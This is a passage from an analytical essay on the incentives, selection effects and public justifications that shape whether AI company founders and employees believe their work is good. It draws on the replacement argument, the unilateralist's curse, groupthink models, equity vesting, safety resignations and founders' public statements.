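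*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reports that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference abstract, cites 2022 work by Ziegler and colleagues, who found that this reasoning explained a complete loss of moral standards in markets where people could trade many units.

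If norms do limit the excuse, it should be especially tempting in AI. Most biologists would condemn a colleague who made a dangerous virus because a rival was about to, but AI researchers have no comparable norm against building the most powerful models, and the field honours the people who build them.

### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for his part in its fraud, later said that if he had refused, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Philosophers disagree about whether wrongdoing can be excused because someone else would have done it anyway.

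The best-known example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarianism, which judges acts only by their consequences, implies that George should take the job, and that this is obviously right. Williams thought many people would doubt that it was right, let alone obviously so. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do. He also thought that George's opposition to these weapons is part of who George is, and that George can't be expected to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful.

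Williams's objection is a stronger challenge to the replacement argument than any of the evidence about speed. Even if George would slow the weapons down by taking the job, Williams would say that the calculation leaves out the importance of his integrity. A founder can answer that eight billion people who never agreed to the risk care more about surviving than about the founder's integrity.

Jonathan Glover defended something close to that answer in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He suspected that people who refuse to do wrong even when refusing helps nobody can be too possessive about their own virtue. But he also showed how badly the excuse can go wrong, using the example of a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. One week, each bandit steals one bowl. The next week, each takes a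 single bean from every bowl and tells himself that nobody will notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a person's share in a large harm counts even when nobody could perceive that share on its own.

A researcher who takes an existing job at an AI company is in George's position, because someone else would otherwise take it. A founder adds a new company, as if George had opened a second weapons laboratory to outdo the first. Companies that speed up AI development resemble Glover's bandits. If ten companies each bring powerful AI forward by two months, each can call its own contribution negligible, but together they bring it forward by twenty months.

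### An argument can be sound and convenient

The replacement argument could be correct, but it also gives a founder who wants to build AI a justification for doing so and a reason to think that their own success is good for everybody. It therefore needs independent review. Similarly, a surgeon who will earn money from an operation may be right that the patient needs it, but the patient should still get a second opinion, preferably from a doctor who won't perform the operation.

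The argument is particularly open to motivated reasoning because nobody can measure its inputs. Take the earlier example, with no influence on competitors, but suppose that a neutral observer thinks the new company would bring powerful AI forward by eight months. The company lowers the risk by 2.5 points and its speed adds about 3.3, so on balance it does harm. A founder who shades each estimate by a fifth in the company's favour gets the opposite answer:

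| | Neutral estimate | Founder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting there first | 25% | 30% |
| How much safer the company is | 10 points | 12 points |
| Risk that each lost year adds | 5 points | 4 points |
| Time lost | 8 months | 6.4 months |
| Overall effect on risk | 0.8 points higher | 1.5 points lower |

Kunda describes a limit on motivated reasoning, which is that people need a case that would persuade a neutral observer. This would hardly restrain the founder, because none of the founder's numbers would look unreasonable to a colleague. A critic could just as easily skew the same numbers in the opposite direction.

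One protection against motivated reasoning is to decide in advance what evidence would end the project. Anthropic partly did this in 2023, when it described a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It said its role would then be to collect the evidence and warn the world, so that such systems could be prevented, and that it should act as though this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary. But it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Those signs would have to be recognised by the people who least want to find them.

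### Risk without self-deception

It is also possible that no one is deceiving themselves. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people with normal values and accurate beliefs would often build AI that they knew might destroy humanity. They would get the benefits, while most of the harm would fall on others.

In one of Grace's examples, a developer who believes nothing false is about to release the largest model so far and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will end humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage the developer's career. If it would end the career entirely, cancelling is worthwhile only for someone who values humanity's future more than 100 times as much as the career. Competition raises that threshold. If there is a 90 percent chance that another company would cause the same disaster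 anyway, cancelling removes only a tenth of the 1 percent risk, and the developer would have to value humanity's future more than 1,000 times as much as the career.

On this account, leaders might not believe that their work is good, so nobody has to explain how they came to believe it. A leader like Grace's developer who told the public that the work was for humanity's benefit would be speaking strategically. Musk has come close to saying publicly that he would take part even if he didn't believe the work was good. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant". He thought the result would probably be good, but said that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

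The essay accepts that incentives play a part but holds that this explanation is overused for most AI leaders. It gives more weight to ordinary over-optimism and to people getting used to enormous risks. One advantage of Grace's account is that it needs fewer assumptions about anyone's psychology. It also implies that a developer who goes ahead only because others would anyway should welcome a rule that stops everybody, since the rule would remove the danger without letting a competitor win. A leader whose conviction came from motivated reasoning would be more likely to find fault with the rule.

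## How AI companies select and keep people who believe

Grace's developer goes ahead while suspecting that the work may be harmful. A company can also be full of people who sincerely think its work is good, even if money never changed anyone's mind, because people who disagreed never joined or have already left.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that a harmful project that affects everyone is more likely to go ahead the more people are able to start it alone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when all of those people want what is best for everyone, because each can misjudge what the project is worth. Those who judge it harmful stay out, but they can't stop someone who overestimates it.

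Suppose a project does more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Ten people each estimate its value, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than 1 in the optimistic direction. Each person has an 84.1 percent chance of avoiding such an error, so the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is therefore about 82 percent.

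For a true value V and N people, the chance is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

| People who could start the project | Chance that someone does, if its value is −1 | Chance if its value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The ten people's errors average out to zero, so they aren't biased. But the highest of ten estimates is typically about 1.5 above the true value, so the most optimistic person thinks the project is worth about +0.5. A journalist who interviewed that person would meet a sincere founder who wants to help humanity and has no financial reason to overestimate the project's value.

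A stake that raised everybody's estimate by 0.5 would make things worse, increasing the chance that someone goes ahead from 82 to 97.5 percent. But in this example, the project would probably have started without a stake, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone's stake influenced them.

One of the paper's historical cases resembles the argument AI founders make. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

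Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and, if they still disagree, discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, good and bad projects are equally common, and people's errors in estimating a project's value are about as large as the real differences between projects. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on an estimate above 1. A founder following this advice would ask why other capable people had looked at the same opportunity and left it alone.

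The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but the replacement argument rests on the opposite assumption. It also assumes that people make independent errors, but many AI founders read the same essays and knew one another. If all ten people made exactly the same error, the chance that somebody goes ahead would fall back to 16 percent.

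The model also does not show that founders are usually wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances began with someone who ignored the consensus. About 84 percent of informed people would approve of the project if its true value were +1, compared with 16 percent if it were −1. The views of informed people who did not found a company are therefore much better evidence about the project than founders’ confidence.

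### Who joins and who stays

The process continues beyond the founders. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations become more uniform for three reasons. People apply to places whose goals they share (attraction), employers choose applicants who seem to fit (selection), and employees leave if they turn out not to fit (attrition).

In an invented example of how quickly these steps add up, 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers think an AI company does good and 700 doubt it. One in five believers applies for a job there, but only one in twenty doubters does. The company hires half of the believers who apply and two-fifths of the doubters who apply, perhaps because believers sound keener in interviews. Each year after that, 10 percent of the believers and 30 percent of the doubters leave.

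| Stage | Believers | Doubters | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified researchers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Applicants | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| New employees | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Still there after three years | 22 | 5 | 82% |

Nobody in the example changes their mind. The share of believers rises most before the company makes any decision, so it could hire with perfect fairness and still end up with a staff of believers.

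In 1998 Schneider and colleagues tested part of the theory on about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations, and found that managers resembled their colleagues in personality more than chance would explain. That supports the general idea, but the study measured personality rather than belief, and people may also grow more alike by working together.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, according to former employees interviewed in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The founders' departure left OpenAI with fewer people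 who were worried about AI, and Anthropic started with a staff who believed that AI was very dangerous and that careful people should build it.

The people who thought AI was too dangerous for anyone to build mostly went elsewhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler's acquaintances aren't a random sample either. Groups that campaign against AI attract and keep people who are sure it will end in disaster, so agreement among them is no better evidence than agreement within an AI lab.

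Anthropic may have selected less strongly for belief as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, about half the staff arrived in 2026, when the company was already famous and a job there could make someone rich. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. Some newcomers may see the work as just a job and hardly think about extinction.

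### What it costs to leave

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, which means employees earn them gradually and lose the unearned ones if they leave. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2 million, a quarter of which vest each year. If the share price triples in the first year, the unvested three-quarters become worth $4.5 million, which the engineer would lose by resigning.

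A doubter who leaves loses the same amount in unvested shares as a believer, so the shares keep both at the company. In the invented example, if the shares cut the doubters' departure rate from 30 to 10 percent a year, believers would make up 68 percent of the group after three years instead of 82 percent. Equity therefore slows the sorting by belief, but it also gives the doubters who stay a reason to keep quiet or to talk themselves out of their doubts.

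Anthropic's employees can sell shares sooner than its founders can, so if many employees resigned in early 2027, that would suggest money had been keeping some of them there. Their resignations wouldn't show that they doubted the mission, since newly rich people also leave to travel or start companies.

The risk of losing their shares also discouraged former OpenAI employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose vested equity likely to be worth millions of dollars.

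Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman called the equity cancellation provision an embarrassment, and *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the ban on criticism.

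A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Those who signed knew what they stood to lose, and the public couldn't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who was afraid to complain. While the terms applied, outsiders probably heard too little from people who had left OpenAI unhappy, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have spoken.

### People who left over safety

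Some researchers resigned anyway and explained why. What they gave up varied a great deal:

| Person | Left | Reason they gave | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | To speak freely about the dangers of AI | Probably few unvested shares, after ten years there; he was 75 and also mentioned his age |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly | Refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million; OpenAI later let him keep it |
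| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Disagreed with its leaders about safety | Any unvested shares, in an amount that isn't public; joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly | All of his Anthropic equity, two months before any of it vested; kept his OpenAI equity |

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the strongest evidence of sincerity, because he expected it to cost him most of what he owned.

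Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, said that safety had lost out to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. He then moved to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. OpenAI lost a critic and Anthropic gained someone who believed in building AI carefully, so views within each company became a little more uniform.

Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, but only the last four months at Anthropic, where equity starts to vest after six months. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. His resignation statement attacked OpenAI just as hard as Anthropic, so it is poorly explained by the possibility that his OpenAI shares might gain from Anthropic's troubles. Mills also notes that researchers who quit other companies over safety, Google in particular,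 had usually worked there for years and had presumably vested their stock.

Coxon worried that Anthropic would compromise safety to stay ahead, though he did not accuse it of having already done so. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so leaving brought him a kind of status too, although he could hardly have counted on it.

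Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concludes that the two disagree about whether competition is a good enough reason to continue.

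When someone like Coxon resigns and someone like Hubinger stays, the share of employees who accept the replacement argument goes up. Support for the argument inside Anthropic could therefore grow for years even without new evidence for it.

### When denial spreads

Sorting assumes that people bring their beliefs with them. Colleagues can also change one another's beliefs, and the spread of denial that Bénabou and Tirole describe comes from an earlier model. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, sets it out in four steps:

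1. A group works on a joint project, and everybody receives the same news about it. The news is good with probability q and bad otherwise.
2. Each person accepts bad news or denies it, for example by explaining it away or forgetting it.
3. People who believe the project is going well carry on, and people who know it is going badly stop.
4. The results arrive. Until then everyone lives with their expectations, which are pleasant if they are hopeful and painful if they aren't.

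The value of carrying on is θH after good news and θL after bad news. A fraction α of each person's result depends on their own actions, and the remaining 1 − α on their colleagues'.

If θL is above zero, optimism helps everyone. A losing sports team still does better if its players keep trying, so a player whose teammates stay hopeful has less bad news to deny. If θL is below zero, colleagues who carry on do damage that a realist must face in addition to the original bad news, so denial spreads.

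Such a group can settle into realism or into denial, and either state can sustain itself, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is the difference between a good project and a bad one, multiplied by the probability of bad news. It reflects how tempting denial is regardless of what colleagues do. The right side is the harm each person suffers when all their colleagues carry on after bad news. When the right side is larger, colleagues' beliefs can determine what each person believes, provided people care a moderate amount about feeling hopeful. If they care very little, they all face the facts, and if they care a great deal, they all deny them.

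Ruth's position can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Good news had a 90 percent probability, but Ruth has just received bad news. The value of θH is 1, θL is −1, and her colleagues determine 70 percent of her result. The left side of the condition is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, and the right side is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, so the condition holds. Carrying on takes 0.1 in effort, and she values a hopeful outlook at a third of the result she looks forward to.

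| | Her colleagues accept the bad news | Her colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Result she expects if she accepts it | 0 | −0.7 |
| Result she expects if she denies it | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Value of the more hopeful outlook | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cost of carrying on by mistake | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Net benefit of denial | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Ruth's mistake loses her 0.1 in effort and 0.3 from the harm that her own work does to her. In the group that denies bad news, she expects only 0.8 because she is partly aware that its members would believe things were going well whether or not they were. She is still better off in denial because the truth has become so much worse. Nobody has paid her or put pressure on her, and she would have faced the facts among realistic colleagues.

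In this model, beliefs mostly spread from managers to workers. A worker can lose their job if a manager ignores bad news, but an over-optimistic worker does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to copy their manager's way of dealing with bad news than managers have to copy theirs. If AI companies work this way, staff who share their chief executive's confidence may have picked it up from the chief executive.

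Bénabou contrasts his own model with one by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which a manager with a strong vision attracts employees who already share it. In Bénabou's model, employees come to share the leader's view once they have joined, especially after bad news.

Real examples suggest that people in such groups often believe what they say. Enron's employees had on average 58 percent of their pension savings in its stock and could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30 percent of its stock on its last day. But Bénabou acknowledges that such evidence comes from case studies and official investigations, and that nobody had formally tested the idea on a whole company.

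AI companies also differ from the model in that people like Hubinger discuss the worst outcome in public. Any collective denial at Anthropic would therefore have to concern something narrower, such as whether the company's presence increases the danger. The model also implies that a group that wants to avoid denial should protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because hardly anyone will want to listen to them afterwards. OpenAI's old exit terms instead discouraged departing employees from criticizing the company.

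### A gap with three explanations

Staff at AI companies have different expectations from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults responded. Most of Anthropic's employees are probably not in the sample, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

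Employees thought on average that AI could do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while working adults put the figure for theirs at 28 percent, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have had different experiences of AI rather than that they hold different theories of the economy.

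Some evidence fits that reading. Of the Anthropic employees who use AI at work, 59 percent said it cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use it at work. The employees have early access to Anthropic's models and know how to use them, so they may well see what is coming sooner than other people do.

But selection would produce the same gap, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company. Financial incentives would too, since employees' shares are worth more if AI advances quickly. The gap of 52 percentage points is the sum of the parts due to inside knowledge, selection and incentives, but the survey measures only the total. Contributions of 40, 10 and 2 points, respectively, would fit the result as well as 5, 40 and 7.

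It also covered how capable AI will become, not whether building it is good. Coxon and Hubinger would probably both have said yes to the question about a Nobel-level discovery. A gap in forecasts can make a company look more united about its mission than it is.

To separate the three parts, researchers would need to compare other groups of people:

| Comparison | If inside knowledge explains the gap | If selection does | If incentive does |
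|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and the public | Little difference | Applicants are much more optimistic | A small difference, if applicants hope for shares |
| The same employees when they join and a year later | They become more optimistic | No change | They become more optimistic as their shares gain value |
| Employees with the same access but more or less valuable shares | No difference | No difference | Those with more valuable shares are more optimistic |

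The most useful comparison would be between employees with more and less valuable shares, because the difference is partly due to luck. Companies often set a grant in dollars and convert it into shares at the current price. An engineer who joined a few weeks before a jump in the valuation could do the same work and see the same models as one who joined a few weeks after it, yet own shares worth far more. If the richer engineers in such pairs are consistently more optimistic, money is the most likely reason. Comparing early employees with recent ones would be less useful, because Anthropic's early staff came largely from the safety community and recent recruits may have joined for other reasons.

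Researchers should also follow people who turned down job offers, and ask former employees again after they have sold their shares. By 2030 they could check who was right about the Nobel-level discovery. If the employees were right, that would support the idea that they had inside knowledge, but they could also have been right because they already expected rapid progress when they joined. Anthropic could run most of these comparisons itself, since it knows who applied, when they joined and what shares it granted them.

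## How founders explain their wealth in public

Outsiders can't survey Anthropic's staff in that way, so they mostly judge the founders by what the founders tell reporters, politicians and audiences. A billionaire founder who claims to work for humanity can expect questions about the money and needs an answer that people will accept. Sociologists have studied such answers since at least 1940, often without asking whether the speaker means them.

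### Motives that an audience will accept

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as the answers people give when someone questions their actions. Every social circle accepts some answers and rejects others, and Mills called the accepted ones a vocabulary of motives. A property developer can tell colleagues that a project was for the money, but a surgeon who said the same about an operation would drive patients away.

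Mills gives the example of a medieval monk who wrote that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God and the salvation of his soul. Modern readers suspect that he wanted to sleep with her. According to Mills, they suspect this because people now readily explain behaviour by sex and seldom by salvation, so their suspicion is not evidence of what the monk felt. Mills thought that Americans in cities had also come to explain a great deal by money. If so, audiences will tend to doubt a founder who claims any other motive, even when the claim is true.

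Mills's theory doesn't imply that stated motives are lies. He argued that before people act, they often think about how they would explain the act, and hold back if they have no good explanation. A founder who has told every recruit that safety comes first would find it awkward to close the safety team, even if the founder started the company to get rich.

But the theory offers no way to find out whether money was the real reason. Campbell (1991), in *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, blames sociology's neglect of motive on this switch from studying what an act means to a person to studying how the person talks about it. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society objects that the approach treats human conduct "as if it were unmotivated".

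### Excuses, justifications and neutralisation

*Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) divides the explanations people give for questionable behaviour into excuses and justifications. People who make an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. Suppose Ruth's company releases a model that criminals use for fraud. She could offer the excuse that "our competitors forced us to release it early" or the justification that "it has helped far more people than it has hurt", and she may sincerely believe either one.

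The person asking for an explanation sometimes suggests one. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes a game warden in Virginia who caught a hunter with an untagged deer and told him he had to remember to tag it first thing. The hunter then said he had been hurrying to get the deer out of the heat and hadn't thought about the tag. Wardens told the researchers that this friendly approach kept armed men calm and saved time. A sympathetic interviewer can also suggest an explanation to a founder, so the founder's published answer may partly reflect how the question was worded.

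People who defend a disputed practice in public seem to prefer justifications. *Public accounts*, a study of letters to newspapers defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols, found four main types. The letter writers denied that the practice hurt anyone, claimed that it did good, claimed authority, or rejected the challenge.

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why young offenders break rules that they mostly accept. Many offenders felt real guilt and admired honest people. Sykes and Matza suggested that they found ways to suspend a rule without rejecting it, and sorted these into five techniques:

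| Technique | How a young offender might use it | How an AI founder might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Bad friends and a bad neighbourhood led me into it | Competition sets the pace, and we can't |
| Denial of injury | I only borrowed the car | Our models haven't caused a catastrophe |
| Denial of the victim | The shopkeeper was a crook | The people at risk are too distant or abstract to picture |
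| Condemnation of the condemners | The police are corrupt | Our critics want attention |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I couldn't let my friends down | I'm doing it for humanity |

Sykes and Matza argued that such reasoning can come before an act and make it possible, as well as afterward to relieve guilt, which is how people usually think of it. They thought offenders saw their own justifications as valid, and they deliberately left open whether they were. An offender who calls the police corrupt, for example, may be right. Their evidence was thin, and they called the research of the time "scattered and fragmentary".

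The theory also fits AI founders imperfectly. It assumes that a person is breaking a rule they accept, but building powerful AI is legal and many people admire it. Calling a founder's reasons "neutralisation" therefore assumes that the founder is doing something wrong, which is the point in dispute. The offenders' higher loyalties were to a group smaller than society, such as a gang, whereas founders appeal to all of humanity. Humanity's survival could justify breaking an ordinary rule. A campaigner against AI who exaggerates a statistic could use the same justification just as easily.

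### Wanting to deserve a fortune

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought successful people also need to convince themselves. In *The Social Psychology of the World Religions*, an essay first published in German in 1915, he observed that fortunate people are seldom satisfied with being fortunate and want to believe that they deserve it, especially in comparison with others. They also want to believe that less fortunate people are getting what they deserve. "Good fortune thus wants to be 'legitimate' fortune", he wrote. By fortune he meant honour, power and pleasure as well as possessions. He thought religion had long given the powerful this reassurance.

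Weber was describing people who want to believe they deserve their fortune, and pretending to deserve it would not satisfy them. He did not claim that such beliefs are always false, and he warned against treating religious ideas only as expressions of class interests.

An experiment published in 2019 by Mario Molina, Mauricio Bucca and Michael Macy supports part of his argument. They randomly gave players of a card game better or worse chances of winning. Winners were more likely than losers to think the game was fair, even when the rules favoured them most heavily.

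Weber thought that privileged people with secure status usually base their dignity on what they are, such as being of noble blood, and that a sense of mission comes more easily to people without status. This doesn't fit AI founders well, since they are rich and talk about their mission constantly. They are more like the traders and craftsmen in his essay, whose religions often encouraged them to act in the world as God's "tool".

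In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello asked why people commit themselves to capitalism when its only built-in aim is to accumulate capital. They argued that people need other reasons to take part, such as an exciting life, some security and the sense that their work serves the common good, and that these reasons change when critics attack them. They found that French management books from the 1960s offered managers secure careers in large firms, while those from the 1990s offered freedom, creativity and a series of projects. Many of these newer attractions came from 1960s critics who had called corporate life stifling.

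AI companies may have done something similar with the criticism that AI is dangerous, since Anthropic recruits people by offering them a chance to make AI safer. Boltanski and Chiapello thought such reasons matter because employees and critics can hold a company to them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he judged it by its own standard of responsibility. But management books show what their authors thought managers wanted to hear, which may not be what managers believed.

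### What the leaders have said about money

The AI leaders' best-known statements about money and mission are mostly justifications, though each could be classified in more than one way:

| Speaker and date | Statement | Closest category | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2015 | He sold DeepMind to Google because he would rather help solve intelligence than build a multibillion-dollar business | Appeal to a higher loyalty | The sale also made him rich |
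| Musk, March 2021 | He was "accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary" | Appeal to a higher loyalty | It may simply describe his plans, since he founded SpaceX with that aim |
| Altman, May 2023 | He had no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it | Rejection of the challenge | Loving the work is also a personal reason for continuing it |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | If he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer | Excuse | It may be an accurate description of how competition limited his choices |
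| Musk, October 2025 | He wanted a huge Tesla pay award for influence over its robots, not to spend | Claim of benefit | Influence is part of a leader's stake, so he was also admitting an interest |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI could create fortunes so large that they threaten society, and the rich have a duty to help | Claim of benefit, as far as it defends his own wealth | He presents such fortunes as a problem, which is hardly a defence of them |

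Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. When Senator John Kennedy said he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman replied, "I'm doing this because I love it," and didn't mention humanity. He held no shares directly, but OpenAI said on its website later that year that he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund.

A year later, on the All-In podcast, Altman gave a more technical explanation. He said that OpenAI's board needed a majority of directors without a financial interest, that he had not needed the money, and that people found this very hard to believe. He has since said he wishes he had taken some equity, if only to stop the questions. C. Wright Mills's theory explains his difficulty well, because people in business are expected to want money and have to explain themselves when they don't. The theory can't be used to determine whether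 Altman was right about his own motives.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which at its height equalled about 2 percent of the American economy, and noted that Musk's had already passed that share. He wrote that AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars, and that people that rich could have too much influence over politics. He supported higher taxes on the rich, possibly including taxes aimed at AI companies, and told other billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would eventually get a badly designed one. He also cited the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth.

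In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Wagman, 2026). Wagman also reports Amodei's view that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future.

Amodei tries to make a vast fortune acceptable by saying what he would do with it and what he would let governments take, rather than arguing, in Weber's terms, that he deserves it. A sceptic could answer that people give up nothing by warning about enormous fortunes while their own are growing, and that a call for taxes costs them money only if a government acts on it. Still, someone who only wanted to protect their money would have done better not to suggest a tax on AI companies.

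Hassabis's 2025 remark is the only clear excuse in the table. He told the Guardian that he would have preferred to do more scientific work first, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cure cancer. Competitors did limit DeepMind's choices to some extent, since ChatGPT's success made Google speed up its own products. But Hassabis also stayed and led that effort. His remark could reflect sincere regret, a wish for credit for caution he didn't exercise, or both.

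### OpenAI's mission in *Empire of AI*

For her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI in 2019, interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring civilisation. In her account, OpenAI's mission attracts talented people, helps to raise money and weakens opposition, and is vague enough for the leaders to reinterpret when their plans change. For example, OpenAI first promised to share its research openly for humanity's benefit, and later argued that keeping its models secret was better for humanity.

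Hao doesn't portray the mission as a simple lie. She has recalled that some people's voices shook when they told her about AGI. Her book describes a company retreat where Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had turned out to be deceitful. He would have had little reason to do this in front of colleagues if the mission were only a sales pitch. These scenes suggest that many people at OpenAI believed in the mission, even if it also served the company's interests.

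Before Hao's book came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had cooperated with two other books and that no book would get everything right, especially when some people were intent on twisting things. This complaint about motives came close to condemning the condemners and didn't answer any particular claim. The blogger Andy Masley later showed that the book had overstated the relative water use of a planned data centre in Chile by a factor of about 1,000, and Hao acknowledged the error. The error weakens part of her case that the companies extract resources as empires did, but it doesn't affect her reporting on OpenAI's culture.

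She also gives less weight to how a mission can restrain leaders. OpenAI's board invoked the mission when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and several researchers later resigned because they thought the company was failing its mission. The restraint was weak, since Altman soon got his job back.

### Chris Olah at the Vatican

Of all the founders, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven, has admitted these pressures most directly in public. He did so in a speech at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI. Olah was the only representative of a big technology company there, according to The Star's *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* (2026). Anthropic published the full speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026).

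Olah began by saying that every frontier AI lab, including Anthropic, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed many people at the labs sincerely meant to do right, but said that "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

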